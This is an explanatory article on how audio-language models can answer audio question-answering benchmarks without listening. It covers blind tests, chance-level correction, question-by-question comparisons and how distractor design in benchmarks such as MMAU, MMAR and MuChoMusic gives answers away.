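# Shortcuts in audio question-answering benchmarks: how models answer without listening, and which test designs prevent it

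## What is an audio question-answering benchmark, and what counts as a shortcut?

An audio question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of recordings with questions about them. Researchers give a model the recordings and questions, then use its accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly, to measure how well it understands speech, music or everyday sounds. Most benchmarks are multiple-choice because a program can grade a chosen option far more easily than a free-form answer.

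Sakshi, Tyagi and colleagues (2024), in *MMAU*, print an item that comes with a short recording and the question of which events are most likely taking place. The options are:

- A. A horse is mooing and a cow is galloping.
- B. A cat is mooing and a dog is galloping.
- C. A horse is galloping and a cow is mooing.
- D. A horse and a cow are galloping.

The model receives the recording as a waveform, a list of numbers that represent air pressure over time. At 16,000 measurements per second, a common rate for speech models, ten seconds of sound become 160,000 numbers. The model receives the question and the four options as text. Researchers call the wrong options distractors. The model replies with a letter or the words of an option, and a scoring program compares the reply with the answer key.

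Someone who has not heard the recording can still narrow down the options using general knowledge about animals. Horses and cats do not moo, which rules out A and B, and C is more likely than D because cows seldom gallop.

### Where a model's guesses come from

Most systems tested on these benchmarks are large audio-language models (LALMs), which are language models joined to an audio encoder so that they can take recordings as well as text. *MuChoMusic* (Weck, Manco and colleagues, 2024) describes a design shared by five open models of the time. The audio encoder turns the waveform into a series of vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise short stretches of the recording. A small trainable module, the adapter, converts those vectors into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model then processes the converted vectors together with the question and options,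 and writes an answer. Qwen-Audio, one of the five, takes its encoder from the speech recogniser Whisper and uses Qwen 7B as its language model. SALMONN, another of the five, uses two encoders, Whisper for speech and BEATs for other sounds, with the language model Vicuna 7B.

The language model in this design is the text backbone. Before anyone attached the audio parts, it had already learned from text that cows moo and that string quartets contain a cello. It also has whatever skill it acquired at multiple-choice tests, including discarding options that make no sense. Training on audio adds to this knowledge and skill without erasing them.

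Newer models use the same arrangement. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) matches eight LALMs of about 3 to 30 billion parameters with their text backbones. Two of the eight, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, have the same backbone. The paper's example of an item that can be answered without the audio also comes from MMAU. The model has to identify the source of a "moo sound", and the word "moo" is enough to identify a cow. When an LALM gets such an item right, the answer alone doesn't show whether it came from the encoder or the backbone.

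### The benchmarks that recur

Six benchmarks appear often in this research. They differ in the sounds they cover and, more importantly for shortcuts, in who wrote the questions and the wrong answers.

Clotho-AQA, from 2022, is the oldest of these benchmarks. In *Clotho-AQA dataset*, Lipping, Sudarsanam and colleagues used 1,991 recordings of 15 to 30 seconds and had crowd workers write six questions for each, four answered with yes or no and two with another single word. Three different workers answered every question, which makes 35,838 question-answer pairs. *AUDITA* (2026) lists ambiguous questions and overlapping sounds among the dataset's limitations.

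MuChoMusic covers only music, with 1,187 four-option questions on 644 tracks. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro generated 2,091 questions, with answers and distractors, from captions written by human listeners. Weck and colleagues then had 222 paid annotators check them against the recordings, and dropped questions where fewer than half of the responses picked the intended answer or more than half accepted a distractor.

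MMAU, the source of the two farmyard items, has 10,000 questions on speech, music and other sounds. The recordings come mainly from 13 existing audio collections. Specialists wrote the questions and answers, and GPT-4 added more answer options. The answers are public for a subset of 1,000 questions called test-mini, and many studies in this field use only that subset.

MMAU also exists in more than one version. According to the *MMAU* repository's readme, a May 2025 revision changed about a quarter of the questions and answers and about 5% of the audio files. The maintainers ask researchers to cite the version they use, but Foo and colleagues do not state theirs. The readme lists a score of 66.15% for Gemini 1.5, while the 2024 paper reports 52.97% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The readme does not attribute the difference to the revision, but a 13-point gap is reason enough to check before comparing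 MMAU scores from different years.

*MMAR* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses new audio collected from internet videos instead of reusing old collections. Its 1,000 questions cover speech, music, other sounds and mixtures of them, and its clips average about 20 seconds. Experts wrote the questions to require several steps of reasoning, and a language model generated the wrong answer options.

*MMSU* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests only speech, with 5,000 four-option questions on 47 tasks, from hearing which word a speaker stresses to detecting sarcasm. The questions come from linguistics textbooks and online sources, and GPT-4o proposed extra answer options under expert guidance. Most recordings come from open datasets, but voice actors recorded more clips for features those datasets did not cover well enough, such as intonation and pauses.

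*MMAU-Pro* (Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to MMAU, with 5,305 questions and recordings of up to ten minutes, nearly all of them newly gathered. Experts wrote the distractors by hand, and questions can have up to ten options. Another 625 questions are open-ended, with no options, and a judge rates the answers. The question writers chose between the formats partly by how easily a reader could eliminate options from the wording, so they were clearly aware of this shortcut.

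In four of the six benchmarks, a language model generated some or all of the wrong answer options, and the systems being tested also contain language models.

### When a route to the answer is a shortcut

A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer without using the ability the question is meant to test. Whether a method counts as a shortcut therefore depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Suppose a question asks which day the speakers in a recorded meeting chose for their next one. A model could answer it from a transcript alone. That is fine if the score is supposed to measure whether the model understands what people say, but the question doesn't test whether the model can detect doubt or irony in a voice.

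A model can use general knowledge without taking a shortcut. Sakshi and colleagues describe answering an MMAU question as a sequence in which the model perceives the sound, draws on knowledge where necessary, and then reasons. A model follows this sequence if it detects a moo in the recording and uses its knowledge that cows moo to answer "cow". It takes a shortcut if it skips the perception and infers "cow" from the answer options.

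The research deals with four main kinds of shortcut:

- Text cues lie in the question and its options, as in the item about the horse and the cow.
- Captions and metadata are text about the recording: a description, a transcript, a title, a list of tags. A cascade, a system that first turns audio into text and then lets a text-only model answer, takes this route by design.
- Short excerpts are enough when one moment of a recording decides the answer. Two seconds of banjo settle which instrument is playing, and that is fair if the question is about instruments. It is a shortcut if the benchmark is supposed to test whether a model can follow a long piece. Researchers look for it by cutting a recording into fragments, equal and contiguous pieces, and playing the model one at a time.
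- Biases of a particular dataset are regularities that hold inside one benchmark and would not help a model elsewhere. On the speech questions of MMAU's main test set, always giving the most frequent choice earns 30.3%, against 25.5% for random guessing. Familiar recordings are a related worry. Ma and colleagues gathered new audio because models may already have met the clips of well-known collections in training.

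These kinds of shortcuts overlap in practice. A model can use the wording to rule out two of four options, then use a brief excerpt of the audio to choose between the other two.

Model scores have risen. On test-mini, Sakshi and colleagues reported 82.2% for human listeners and 54.9% for the best LALM of 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Foo and colleagues later measured 77.4% for the open model Qwen3-Omni. The comparison is rough because the two teams scored replies differently and may have used different versions of the questions. Someone who takes the human and Qwen3-Omni scores at face value will still conclude that open models now understand recordings almost as well as people do, but that conclusion is justified only if the model used the sound to get its answers right.

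Researchers working on text and images ran into the same problem earlier, as Foo and colleagues point out. In natural language inference, a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018 Adam Poliak and colleagues withheld the premise, and their hypothesis-only baselines still reached high accuracy because the hypotheses contained habits of wording that gave away the answer. For instance, a writer asked for a contradiction may just add "not", and a classifier can learn to link that word with contradiction without comparing the sentences. The equivalent in visual question answering is a question-only baseline, which withholds the picture. A model asked to name the colour of a banana will do well by answering "yellow", even without seeing the picture.

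The audio version of this check is the blind test, in which researchers give the model the question and options but leave out the audio or replace it with silence or noise. The test measures the text prior, which is how much of the benchmark a model can answer from text and general knowledge alone.

### Chance level

A blind score means little without the chance level, which is the score expected from pure guessing. With four options per question, the chance level is 25%. When the number of options varies, the chance level is the average of 1/*k* across all questions, where *k* is the number of options for each question. A test with 800 four-option questions and 200 two-option questions therefore has a chance level of 30%.

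The correction for random guessing is large enough to change conclusions. Ma and colleagues give a random baseline of 29.3% for MMAR because some of its questions have only two or three options, while Foo and colleagues use 25%. A model that scored 31% without audio would be six points above the 25% baseline but less than two points above the 29.3% one. For MMAU-Pro, Kumar and colleagues report a baseline of 23.4%, and Foo and colleagues, who counted only the multiple-choice questions, report 25.9%. In Clotho-AQA, random guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right.

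A model can also score above the guessing rate by luck. On 1,000 four-option questions, a guesser will usually score between 22% and 28%, so a score of 27% doesn't show that a model did better than guessing. Ma and colleagues ran a significance test that allowed for the varying number of options and for the many models they compared. In their 2025 evaluation, none of the open LALMs did significantly better than guessing on MMAR, though they counted broader multimodal models such as Qwen2.5-Omni separately. Open models have since scored well above that level, with Foo and colleagues finding about 70% for Qwen3-Omni.

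Some models score far below chance, mostly because their replies don't follow the expected format. The version of Qwen2-Audio without instruction training got 5.2% on test-mini because it seldom selected an option. On MuChoMusic, only 71.6% of the replies from a music model called MusiLingo matched any option, and its accuracy was 21.1%. Scoring programs can lower scores further by rejecting right answers in unexpected wording. When Foo and colleagues checked 185 replies that were hard to score for this reason, the benchmarks' official text-matching programs matched human markers' verdicts on 26.0% of them, while a language model acting as judge matched them on 97.2%.

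The 25% chance level for four-option questions also applies only to a guesser who knows nothing. A guesser who can rule out two options from the wording has a 50% chance of being right. Accuracy well above 25% therefore doesn't prove that a model used the audio, even when the audio was provided.

### Solvable without audio, or ignoring the audio?

People often confuse the claim that a benchmark can be solved at least partly without audio with the claim that a model ignores audio. The first is about the questions, and a score well above chance without the audio supports it. The second is about what the model does when it has the recording. To support it, researchers have to change the recording and see whether the answers change.

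Neither claim implies the other. A model that can answer a question from its wording may still use the recording when it has one. A model can also ignore the audio on a benchmark that nobody could solve without it, in which case it will score at about chance.

When Sakshi and colleagues replaced the MMAU recordings with random noise, SALMONN's score hardly changed. This suggests that the model gets little from the audio, but it isn't evidence that MMAU is easy to answer without listening, because SALMONN scored only 33.7% on test-mini even with the recordings, where guessing gives 26%. On MuChoMusic, SALMONN's accuracy fell significantly when Weck and colleagues substituted noise or a different track. The two teams seem to have tested different sizes of the model, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model that ignores audio on one benchmark may still use it on another.

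Total scores can also understate how much the audio affects a model's answers. A model may have the same accuracy with and without the recording even if the audio changed many of its answers, as long as equal numbers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Detecting this requires comparing the answers question by question.

Results from noise tests can be interpreted in opposite ways. Wang and colleagues added noise to the MMSU recordings, at up to the same amplitude as the original sound, and accuracy dropped only slightly. They concluded that the models were using the audio and not just the text. Sakshi and colleagues took small drops as a sign that models were not using the audio, but they had replaced the sound entirely, while Wang and colleagues left the speech in place under the noise. Because the speech was still partly audible, the MMSU result could come from a model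 that recognizes speech well through noise or from one that never used the audio.

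## How many questions can be answered without any audio?

Researchers measure how much of a benchmark can be answered from the text alone by withholding the recording completely, not just adding noise to it. They do this in four ways, and the choice of method affects the result.

### Four ways to withhold the recording

The first method is to give the questions to the original text-only language model that the LALM was built on. This model cannot process audio, so any score above chance comes from the wording of the questions and options and from general knowledge.

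The second is to give the LALM itself the question and options without the recording. This score also reflects what the model learned during audio training about the questions and answers people write for recordings. However, some questions begin with a phrase such as "Based on the given audio", and the model may output a request for the missing file instead of an answer.

The other two ways replace the recording with silence (a waveform of all zeros) or with Gaussian noise, a steady hiss made by drawing each value of the waveform at random from a bell curve. The model then gets its usual kind of input, but its answer may depend on the silence or hiss as well as the text. For instance, it could mistake the hiss for rain or infer from the silence that nobody is speaking.

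Foo and colleagues left the audio out because Li, Lin and Lee (2025) had found, in *When Silence Matters*, that silence disturbs a model's answers. Li and colleagues gave six open LALMs school arithmetic, science and general knowledge questions that need no audio. Each model answered them first with no audio attached, and then again with five seconds of silence, Gaussian noise or everyday sound.

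Accuracy usually fell a little, but more answers changed than the difference in accuracy shows. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B solved 79.15% of the arithmetic problems both with and without the silent file, but 10.2% of its answers switched between right and wrong, about half in each direction. For Phi-4-Multimodal on the science questions, silence lowered accuracy from 78.8% to 76.3% and switched 15.7% of the answers. Both models always picked the most probable next word, so random sampling doesn't explain the switches. Silence affected the answers about as much as noise did, and the effect grew with the length of the silence, up to the 30 seconds that Li and colleagues tried.

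These were text problems, so silence may have a larger or smaller effect on questions about sound. Most likely, testing with silence gives a usable average score but does not reliably show which questions a model can answer without audio.

### What models score without the recording

Foo and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, testing eight LALMs on MMAU's test-mini, MMAR and the multiple-choice part of MMAU-Pro. Each LALM answered the questions with and without the recording, and its text backbone answered them too. A program extracted the chosen option from each reply, and when it failed, Claude 4.5 Haiku identified the option. The table gives the averages as percentages.

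| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Text backbone | Chance level used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU test-mini | 68.6 | 44.6 | 37.4 | 25.0 |
| MMAR | 56.5 | 34.2 | 30.4 | 25.0 |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0 | 36.0 | 29.5 | 25.9 |

On MMAU, text-only models with no audio training score 12 points above chance, and the large audio-language models (LALMs) built from them score nearly 20 points above chance when given no audio. Scores without audio are closer to chance on the other two benchmarks. On MMAR, the text-only models average only about one point above chance if chance is set at 29.3%, which accounts for questions with two or three options.

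Blind scores vary widely between models. On the same 1,000 MMAU questions, they range from 28.1% for DeSTA-2.5 to 60.9% for Audio Flamingo 3. A blind score therefore depends on the model as well as the benchmark. Even the highest score is only a lower limit on how much the text reveals about the answers, since a model better at guessing might score higher.

Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B share a backbone, which scores 45.5% on MMAU. With the recordings, the two models score almost the same, at 75.0% and 74.8%. Without them, Audio Flamingo 3 still scores 60.9%, while Qwen2.5-Omni scores 48.7%. The recordings therefore add 26 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and 14 for Audio Flamingo 3, a difference in how much they gain from audio that can't be seen in the usual scores. However, Audio Flamingo 3 also had fewer questions left on which to improve.

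*Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (He, Du and colleagues, 2025) replaced the audio with 30 seconds of silence and tested five open LALMs, including Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. The models averaged 49.8% on MMAU test-mini, where guessing gives 25.5%. They scored 54.8% on questions about everyday sounds, 52.0% on music and 42.7% on speech. Foo and colleagues also found speech questions the hardest of the three to answer without audio.

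On MMSU, the all-speech benchmark, the five models averaged 37.8% when given silence instead of audio. They scored 44.7% on its reasoning questions and 31.2% on its perception questions, which ask about features of the sound. One would expect this gap if the models were working from text, because general knowledge can suggest what a speaker probably meant but not which syllable the speaker stressed.

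He and colleagues report an average of 36.6% for five models on MMAR, but that figure is probably wrong. Kimi-Audio's score with silence is 46.5% in one of their tables and 40.5% in another. The first table also lists its scores on four groups of questions as 39.1%, 40.5%, 40.4% and, for signal-level questions, 53.5%. For the overall score to be 46.5%, signal-level questions would have to make up nearly half of MMAR. There seem to be only 43 of them out of 1,000, since all five models' scores on them are multiples of 1/43. With 40.5% for Kimi-Audio, the five-model average falls to 35.4%, about six points above guessing.

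In *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation*, López, Kesiraju and Luque (2025) separately gave the questions to three text-only models, two of which are also backbones in the eight-model comparison. The best, Google's open 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, scored 48.3% on MMAU test-mini, 35.8% on MMAR and 38.9% on MMSU. Its MMAU score is higher than the published scores of three early LALMs that did have the recordings: LTU-AS (18.9%), SALMONN (33.7%) and Qwen-Audio-Chat (43.1%). The comparison is imperfect because Gemma answered the revised MMAU of May 2025, while at least SALMONN's score comes from the original version. Newer LALMs are well ahead of Gemma. In the same tests, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 73.3% on MMAU with the recordings.

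In the noise test that Sakshi and colleagues ran on MMAU in 2024, the music model MuLLaMa's score barely changed, as with SALMONN, while the scores of GAMA, Qwen2-Audio-Instruct and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell considerably. MuLLaMa's score had little room to fall, since it was only 30.7% on the main test set with the real recordings. The test is more informative about Gemini 1.5 Pro, which started at 53.0%.

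The MMAR team also replaced the audio with noise. *AuDiR* (Wei, Ma and Chen, 2026) reports that every model's score fell but one model stayed above chance, which the MMAR team attributed to clues in the wording that had survived three rounds of review.

### Correcting for guessing

Foo and colleagues conclude that models retain 60–72% of their full scores without any audio. They measure this with the text-prior rate, which is accuracy without audio divided by accuracy with audio. The rate is 65.1% on MMAU, 60.5% on MMAR and 72.1% on MMAU-Pro.

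The text-prior rate counts correct guesses as retained performance. Suppose a model scores 50% with the recordings on a four-option benchmark whose text contains no clues to the answers. Without the recordings it can only guess, so it scores 25%, and its text-prior rate is 25/50, or 50%. A reader could easily conclude that the text alone is enough for half of the questions the model gets right. A weaker model that scores 30% with the recordings would have a rate of 83% on the same benchmark.

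Subtracting the chance level removes this effect. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, where it succeeds at the chance rate *c*. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, and solving for *k* gives (accuracy − *c*)/(1 − *c*). On MMAU, the eight models together "know" about 26% of the answers without audio and 58% with it. Dividing one by the other gives the retained share, and because 1 − *c* cancels, the calculation is short:

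(44.6 − 25) / (68.6 − 25) = 19.6 / 43.6 ≈ 45%

| Benchmark | Text-prior rate | Retained share with chance subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| MMAU test-mini | 65% | 45% |
| MMAR, chance level 25% | 61% | 29% |
| MMAR, chance level 29.3% | 61% | 18% |
| MMAU-Pro, chance level 25.9% | 72% | 42% |

Correcting for chance changes the benchmarks' ranking as well as the size of the problem. MMAU-Pro has the highest uncorrected text-prior rate of the three, largely because models score lower on it than on the others when given the recordings. After chance is subtracted, MMAU is slightly more exposed to shortcuts than MMAU-Pro, and MMAR is clearly the least exposed.

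Correction widens the differences between models. On MMAU, it lowers the text-prior rate, the share of a model's performance attributed to text, from 43% to 8% for DeSTA-2.5 and from 48% to 11% for Phi-4-Multimodal, but only from 81% to 72% for Audio Flamingo 3.

The formula is a simplification because it assumes that a model either can answer a question or guesses at random among all the options. A model that always rules out two of the three wrong options and then guesses will score 50% on average, the same as a model that can answer a third of the questions and guesses on the rest. This seems acceptable for a summary, because eliminating options based on their wording is one of the shortcuts the test should detect.

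The result also depends on calculating the chance level correctly. For MMAR, López and colleagues give a random-choice score of 33.0%, which they attribute to the 17.1% of questions that have only two options. If the other questions have four options, the expected score is 0.171 × 50% + 0.829 × 25% = 29.3%, the rate used by both the MMAR team and He and colleagues. In López and colleagues' text-only tests, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2% and 32.4%, slightly below chance if chance is 33.0% but about three points above it if chance is 29.3%.

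### Why blind scores differ between studies

The same text model can get quite different scores on nominally the same benchmark. On MMAU test-mini, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.5% in tests by Foo and colleagues and 34.8% in tests by López and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B scored lower in the first set of tests (28.4%) than in the second (37.5%). A difference in question difficulty should move both models' scores in the same direction, so the revision of MMAU cannot fully explain these results. The two teams also used different prompts and different rules for interpreting the replies.

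The LALMs show something similar. On MMAU, the models scored almost the same with the audio omitted as with silence (38.3% and 38.8% for Qwen2-Audio, 48.7% and 48.5% for Qwen2.5-Omni). On MMAR, Qwen2-Audio scored higher with silence (33.1%, against 26.0% with the audio omitted), but Qwen2.5-Omni scored lower (32.4%, against 41.3%). Silence may explain part of these differences, but different teams ran the two tests, so its effect can't be separated from that of the prompts and scoring. The differences, of about seven and nine points, are as large as the whole text prior that the corrected figures suggest for MMAR.

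Refusals are one likely cause. *ESCUCHA* (López, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) gave text-only models the questions from a new benchmark of Spanish speech, on which guessing scores 23.05%. Qwen3-4B scored 41.0%. Two versions of Google's newer and larger Gemma 4 scored only 23.8% and 19.5%, but they declined to answer 53% and 32% of the questions, often asking for the missing audio, and the scoring counted every refusal as wrong. The larger Gemma 4 model was right on about half of the questions it did answer. It may have declined the hardest ones, so this is not a fair estimate of what it would score if forced to guess, but it shows how far a blind score can understate what a model can get right from the text alone.

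A similar problem probably affected the backbones in the eight-model comparison. On MMAU-Pro, the backbones of DeSTA-2.5 and Voxtral-Mini scored 20.3% and 20.0%, against a chance level of 25.9%. Guessing on more than 4,000 questions would almost never produce a score that low. Refusals, or replies that named no option, are a more plausible explanation, and they would make the backbones' average too low. Foo and colleagues found that most LALMs score higher without audio than their backbones do, and suggest that audio training strengthens the text prior. However, some of that rise could come from LALMs picking an option more often.

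Most errors of this sort lower a blind score, so a score well above chance is good evidence that the text helps. A score near chance means little without a check of how often the model declined to answer.

### Does a model answer from the text when it has the recording?

To compare the answers with and without audio question by question, Foo and colleagues sorted the questions into four categories for each model:

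- Text-solvable: right both with and without the audio.
- Audio-needed: right with the audio, wrong without it.
- Audio-harmful: wrong with the audio, right without it.
- Unsolvable: wrong both times.

They further split the audio-needed questions by whether a fragment of the recording was enough to answer them. On average across the eight models, 29.1% of MMAU questions were audio-needed. The other shares can be calculated from the total scores by subtraction.

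| MMAU test-mini | Right without audio | Wrong without audio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with audio | 39.5% (text-solvable) | 29.1% (audio-needed) | 68.6% |
| Wrong with audio | 5.1% (audio-harmful) | 26.3% (unsolvable) | 31.4% |
| Total | 44.6% | 55.4% | 100% |

The category names are stronger than a single pair of answers can justify. If the model guessed at random without the audio, it would still be right a quarter of the time. It gets 68.6% of questions right with the recordings, so about 17% of the whole benchmark would be classed as text-solvable by luck, even if the text contained no clues. "Unsolvable" means only that one model missed the question both with and without the audio.

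He and colleagues use a related measure, but replace the recording with silence instead of removing it. They score a question +1 if the model is right only with the real audio, −1 if it is right only with silence, and 0 otherwise. They describe a zero as meaning that the model gives the same answer either way, but a model can also score zero by switching from one wrong option to another, in which case the audio did affect its answer.

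On MMAU, when a model answered a question correctly without the audio, it also answered correctly with the audio 89% of the time, compared with 53% when its answer without the audio was wrong. On MMAR, the figures are about 77% and 46%. The model may choose an answer from the text and keep it when given the recording. But the same pattern would appear if the questions that are easy to guess were also easy to answer by ear. For example, a model that infers "cow" from the word "moo" would probably also recognise the sound.

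Cases in which the text points to the wrong answer are revealing. *Don't CLAP* (Cheng and Lerch, 2026) tests such cases with music captions instead of a question-answering benchmark. For each of 400 ten-second recordings, it pairs a correct caption with a false one that swaps one property between two instruments. For example, if the guitar is distorted and the piano is clean, the false caption describes a distorted piano and a clean guitar. Other pairs swap which instrument has the melody or enters first. Qwen2-Audio first chose the likelier caption in each pair without any audio, then judged the captions against the recording. Cheng and Lerch compared its choices in the two conditions.

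| Property swapped | Accuracy without audio | Accuracy with audio | With audio, where the blind choice was right | With audio, where the blind choice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melody or accompaniment | 68% | 72% | 86% | 42% |
| Which instrument enters first | 57% | 69% | 92% | 38% |
| Timbre | 68% | 64% | 65% | 62% |

A model that relied on the recording would do about equally well whether its blind choice had been right or wrong. Qwen2-Audio did so only on timbre. On the other two properties, when its blind choice was wrong, it scored below chance (50%) with the recording, which means it usually kept the wrong answer even though the recording contained the evidence against it.

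Cheng and Lerch confirmed the weakness with 300 pairs of mixes in which the same two instruments enter in opposite orders. Each caption is true of one mix and false of the other, so a model that always picks the same caption is right half the time. Qwen2-Audio was right 53.7% of the time, not clearly better than chance. They made the mixes by muting one instrument for the first five seconds, so the recordings may sound unlike the model's training data. The experiment also covers only one 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, and it used a different prompt when the model chose without audio. It shows that a model can still guess from the text when it has the audio, but not how often newer models do.

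The results on speech questions rule out the claim that these models don't listen at all. When Foo and colleagues removed the recordings, average accuracy on these questions across eight LALMs fell by 27.7 points on MMAU, 27.0 on MMAR and 24.7 on MMAU-Pro. The instability that silence causes can't explain the drop, because it changes right answers to wrong ones and wrong answers to right ones at similar rates. On MMAU as a whole, by contrast, the audio turned wrong answers into right ones nearly six times as often as it did the reverse.

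A drop of 27 points shows that the models used the speech recordings, but they may have used little more than the words, which a transcript would also supply.

Other parts of the benchmarks depend much less on the recording:

| Questions | Number | With audio | Without audio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sounds, MMAU | 333 | 72.8% | 47.2% | 25.6 points |
| Music, MMAU | 334 | 65.9% | 47.1% | 18.8 points |
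| Everyday sounds, MMAU-Pro | 1,047 | 44.5% | 41.6% | 2.9 points |
| Open-ended, MMAU-Pro | 625 | 66.0% | 67.9% | −1.9 points |

The third row is the most worrying. The models gained about 26 points from everyday sounds on MMAU, so they can use such recordings, yet they gained almost nothing on MMAU-Pro. The newer questions may ask for details that the models can't detect. If so, the 44.5% score comes mostly from text-based answers and lucky guesses, and better guessing would look the same as better hearing. Foo and colleagues suggest that the recordings distracted the models on the open-ended questions. The language model grading the answers may also have accepted plausible replies that had no basis in the recording.

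### Blind tests of commercial models

Nearly all the results so far come from open models, but *MedMosaic* (2026), a benchmark of medical recordings, also tests Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash without audio. Gemini scored 60.5% with the recordings and 38.1% without them. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B fell from 42.8% to 30.8%, and Audio Flamingo 3 from 24.1% to 21.0%. *MedMosaic* calls all three drops substantial, which is hard to accept for Audio Flamingo 3's three points. The text-prior rates (the score without audio divided by the score with it) are 63%, 72% and 87%. The model that did worst with the recordings has the highest rate, as expected from a measure that doesn't subtract correct guesses.

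The newest commercial model in these tests is Gemini-3.8-flash. Wei and colleagues gave it 201 four-option questions, most of which require measuring something in a sound, such as working out a car's speed from the change in its engine's pitch as it passes. They also supplied the rule needed for each question, such as the formula that links pitch to speed. Without the recordings, the model scored 23.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that the text alone gives this model little help in choosing the right answer.

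With the recording and the same text, however, Gemini-3.8-flash scored only 31.3%. The seven-point gain could be luck, since the test had just 201 questions. When Wei and colleagues also wrote out the relevant measurements, such as the two engine pitches, the score rose to 98.5%. The model could apply the rules almost perfectly when given the measurements, but it seldom extracted them from the sound.

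The model's text-prior rate on these questions is 76% (23.9/31.3), compared with an average of 65% for the eight open models on MMAU. The MMAU rate partly reflects questions that models can answer from the text. On these questions, the model's score without audio is at chance, and the rate is high only because it did so poorly with the recordings.

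## What in the question and the answer options gives the answer away?

### Words in the question

The simplest clue is a word that names the sound, such as "moo" in the MMAU item that Foo and colleagues use as their example. The word imitates the noise, so a model can identify the cow without listening. If the question asked about "the animal sound" instead, the answer would be the same, but the model would have to recognise the cow from the audio.

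He et al. found less obvious clues in a set of 571,118 multiple-choice questions they generated to train LALMs. One question asks which mechanical sound is "continuously present", and the options are a passing train, a revving motorcycle, screeching brakes and a running engine. Only the engine is likely to make a steady sound. Another asks what sound a car's tires make "as it accelerates". In the correct answer they squeal "while moving fast", and one distractor can be ruled out because it has them screeching "while stopping".

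He et al. call this explicit logical reasoning, meaning that a model can infer the answer from clues in the text. To estimate how common it is, they gave three LALMs 30 seconds of silence with each question and kept the 313,177 questions that at least two of the models still got right. They then gave Qwen3-235B, a text-only model, each of these questions with its options and correct answer, and had it judge whether the text gave the answer away. It found a clue in 31.1% of these questions.

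Of the questions that contained clues, 85.1% came from CompA-R, a collection of reasoning questions. The published counts imply that Qwen3-235B found a clue in about 56% of the CompA-R questions it judged, but in only about 9% of those from the other six sources. Reasoning questions usually have to describe a situation, and the description can contain the clue.

### Options that don't answer the question

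Other clues are in the options. Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Really Listening?*, gave the MuChoMusic questions to 11 text-only models and told them to guess, because the standard prompt often made them decline. One question is "Which instrument initiates the piece?", and the model has to choose from:

- A. Synthesizer
- B. Rueful tune
- C. Acoustic guitar
- D. Vocals

Llama 3.1 70B ruled out B because a rueful tune isn't an instrument. It then chose C, the correct answer, based on how songs usually begin. According to its explanation, an instrument often sets the tone before the vocals come in, synthesizers are not always the first choice for an opening, and acoustic guitar is a popular one, especially in folk, rock and pop.

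Ruling out B works whatever the recording contains and raises the chance of a correct guess from one in four to one in three. The rest of the reasoning relies on what is common and would have failed on a track that opens with a synthesizer.

Options like "Rueful tune" are there by design. On MuChoMusic, Weck and colleagues planned three different distractors for each question:

- Incorrect but related: it would answer the question, but it is wrong for this track.
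- Correct but unrelated: it is true of the track but doesn't answer the question.
- Incorrect and unrelated: it is false and doesn't answer the question.

A careful reader can often rule out two of the three distractors. For example, one question asks which two instruments carry the melody, and the correct answer is a string section and a bansuri flute. Two of the distractors are "The tempo is slow and steady" and a statement that the song may be playing in a Hindi movie. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small text-only model, gave the correct answer a probability of about 96%. This is one of the most extreme cases that Zang and colleagues print, and the average across MuChoMusic was about 57%.

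The correct but unrelated distractor can also reveal something about the recording. Another MuChoMusic question is about genre, with the options "Acoustic folk", "Techno", "Features acoustic guitars" and "Indie Folk". The third option isn't a genre, but it suggests that the track has acoustic guitars, which makes techno unlikely. Ten of the 11 text-only models chose the correct answer, "Indie Folk".

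Their explanations for choosing it over "Acoustic folk" contradict each other. DeepSeek-V3's explanation was that indie folk is the more specific genre, while Llama 3.1 405B's was that it covers a broader range of styles. When models' explanations for the same choice conflict, they are weak evidence of what produced it. The label "indie folk" may have been more common in their training data. The same caution applies to Llama's explanation of the guitar answer.

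Weck and colleagues also measured how each kind of distractor affects accuracy when models have the recordings. Five open models first chose between the correct answer and one distractor. Accuracy was lowest when that distractor was incorrect but related, while the two unrelated kinds made the task easier by similar amounts. When two of the three distractors were left in place, accuracy was highest when the related one was removed.

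Weck and colleagues concluded that the models pay too little attention to the audio, since they struggle when the text alone doesn't reveal the answer. Their experiment shows that unrelated options make a question easier, but it doesn't show that the models ignored the recording, because related distractors are also harder to reject by ear. In one question where the correct answer is a ukulele, the distractors are a mandolin, a piano and "The tempo is medium". A person listening to the track would also find the mandolin the hardest to rule out.

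The best text-only model tested by Zang and colleagues scored 56.4% on MuChoMusic. A model that discarded both unrelated distractors and then guessed would average 50%, so elimination could account for most of the best model's advantage over random guessing.

Even distractors meant to prevent guessing can make elimination easier. *SEABED* (Rajgarhia, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Southeast Asian speech, includes options such as "cannot be determined from the audio" to catch models that tend to choose cautious answers. These options are never correct, so a model that has learned this can rule them out.

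### Knowledge of what is common

Even with better options, models can guess what is common. For *HumMusQA* (Weck, Puentes and colleagues, 2026), three music theory experts wrote 320 four-option questions, answered each other's questions, and flagged distractors that were too easy to rule out. Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored 42.7% from the text alone.

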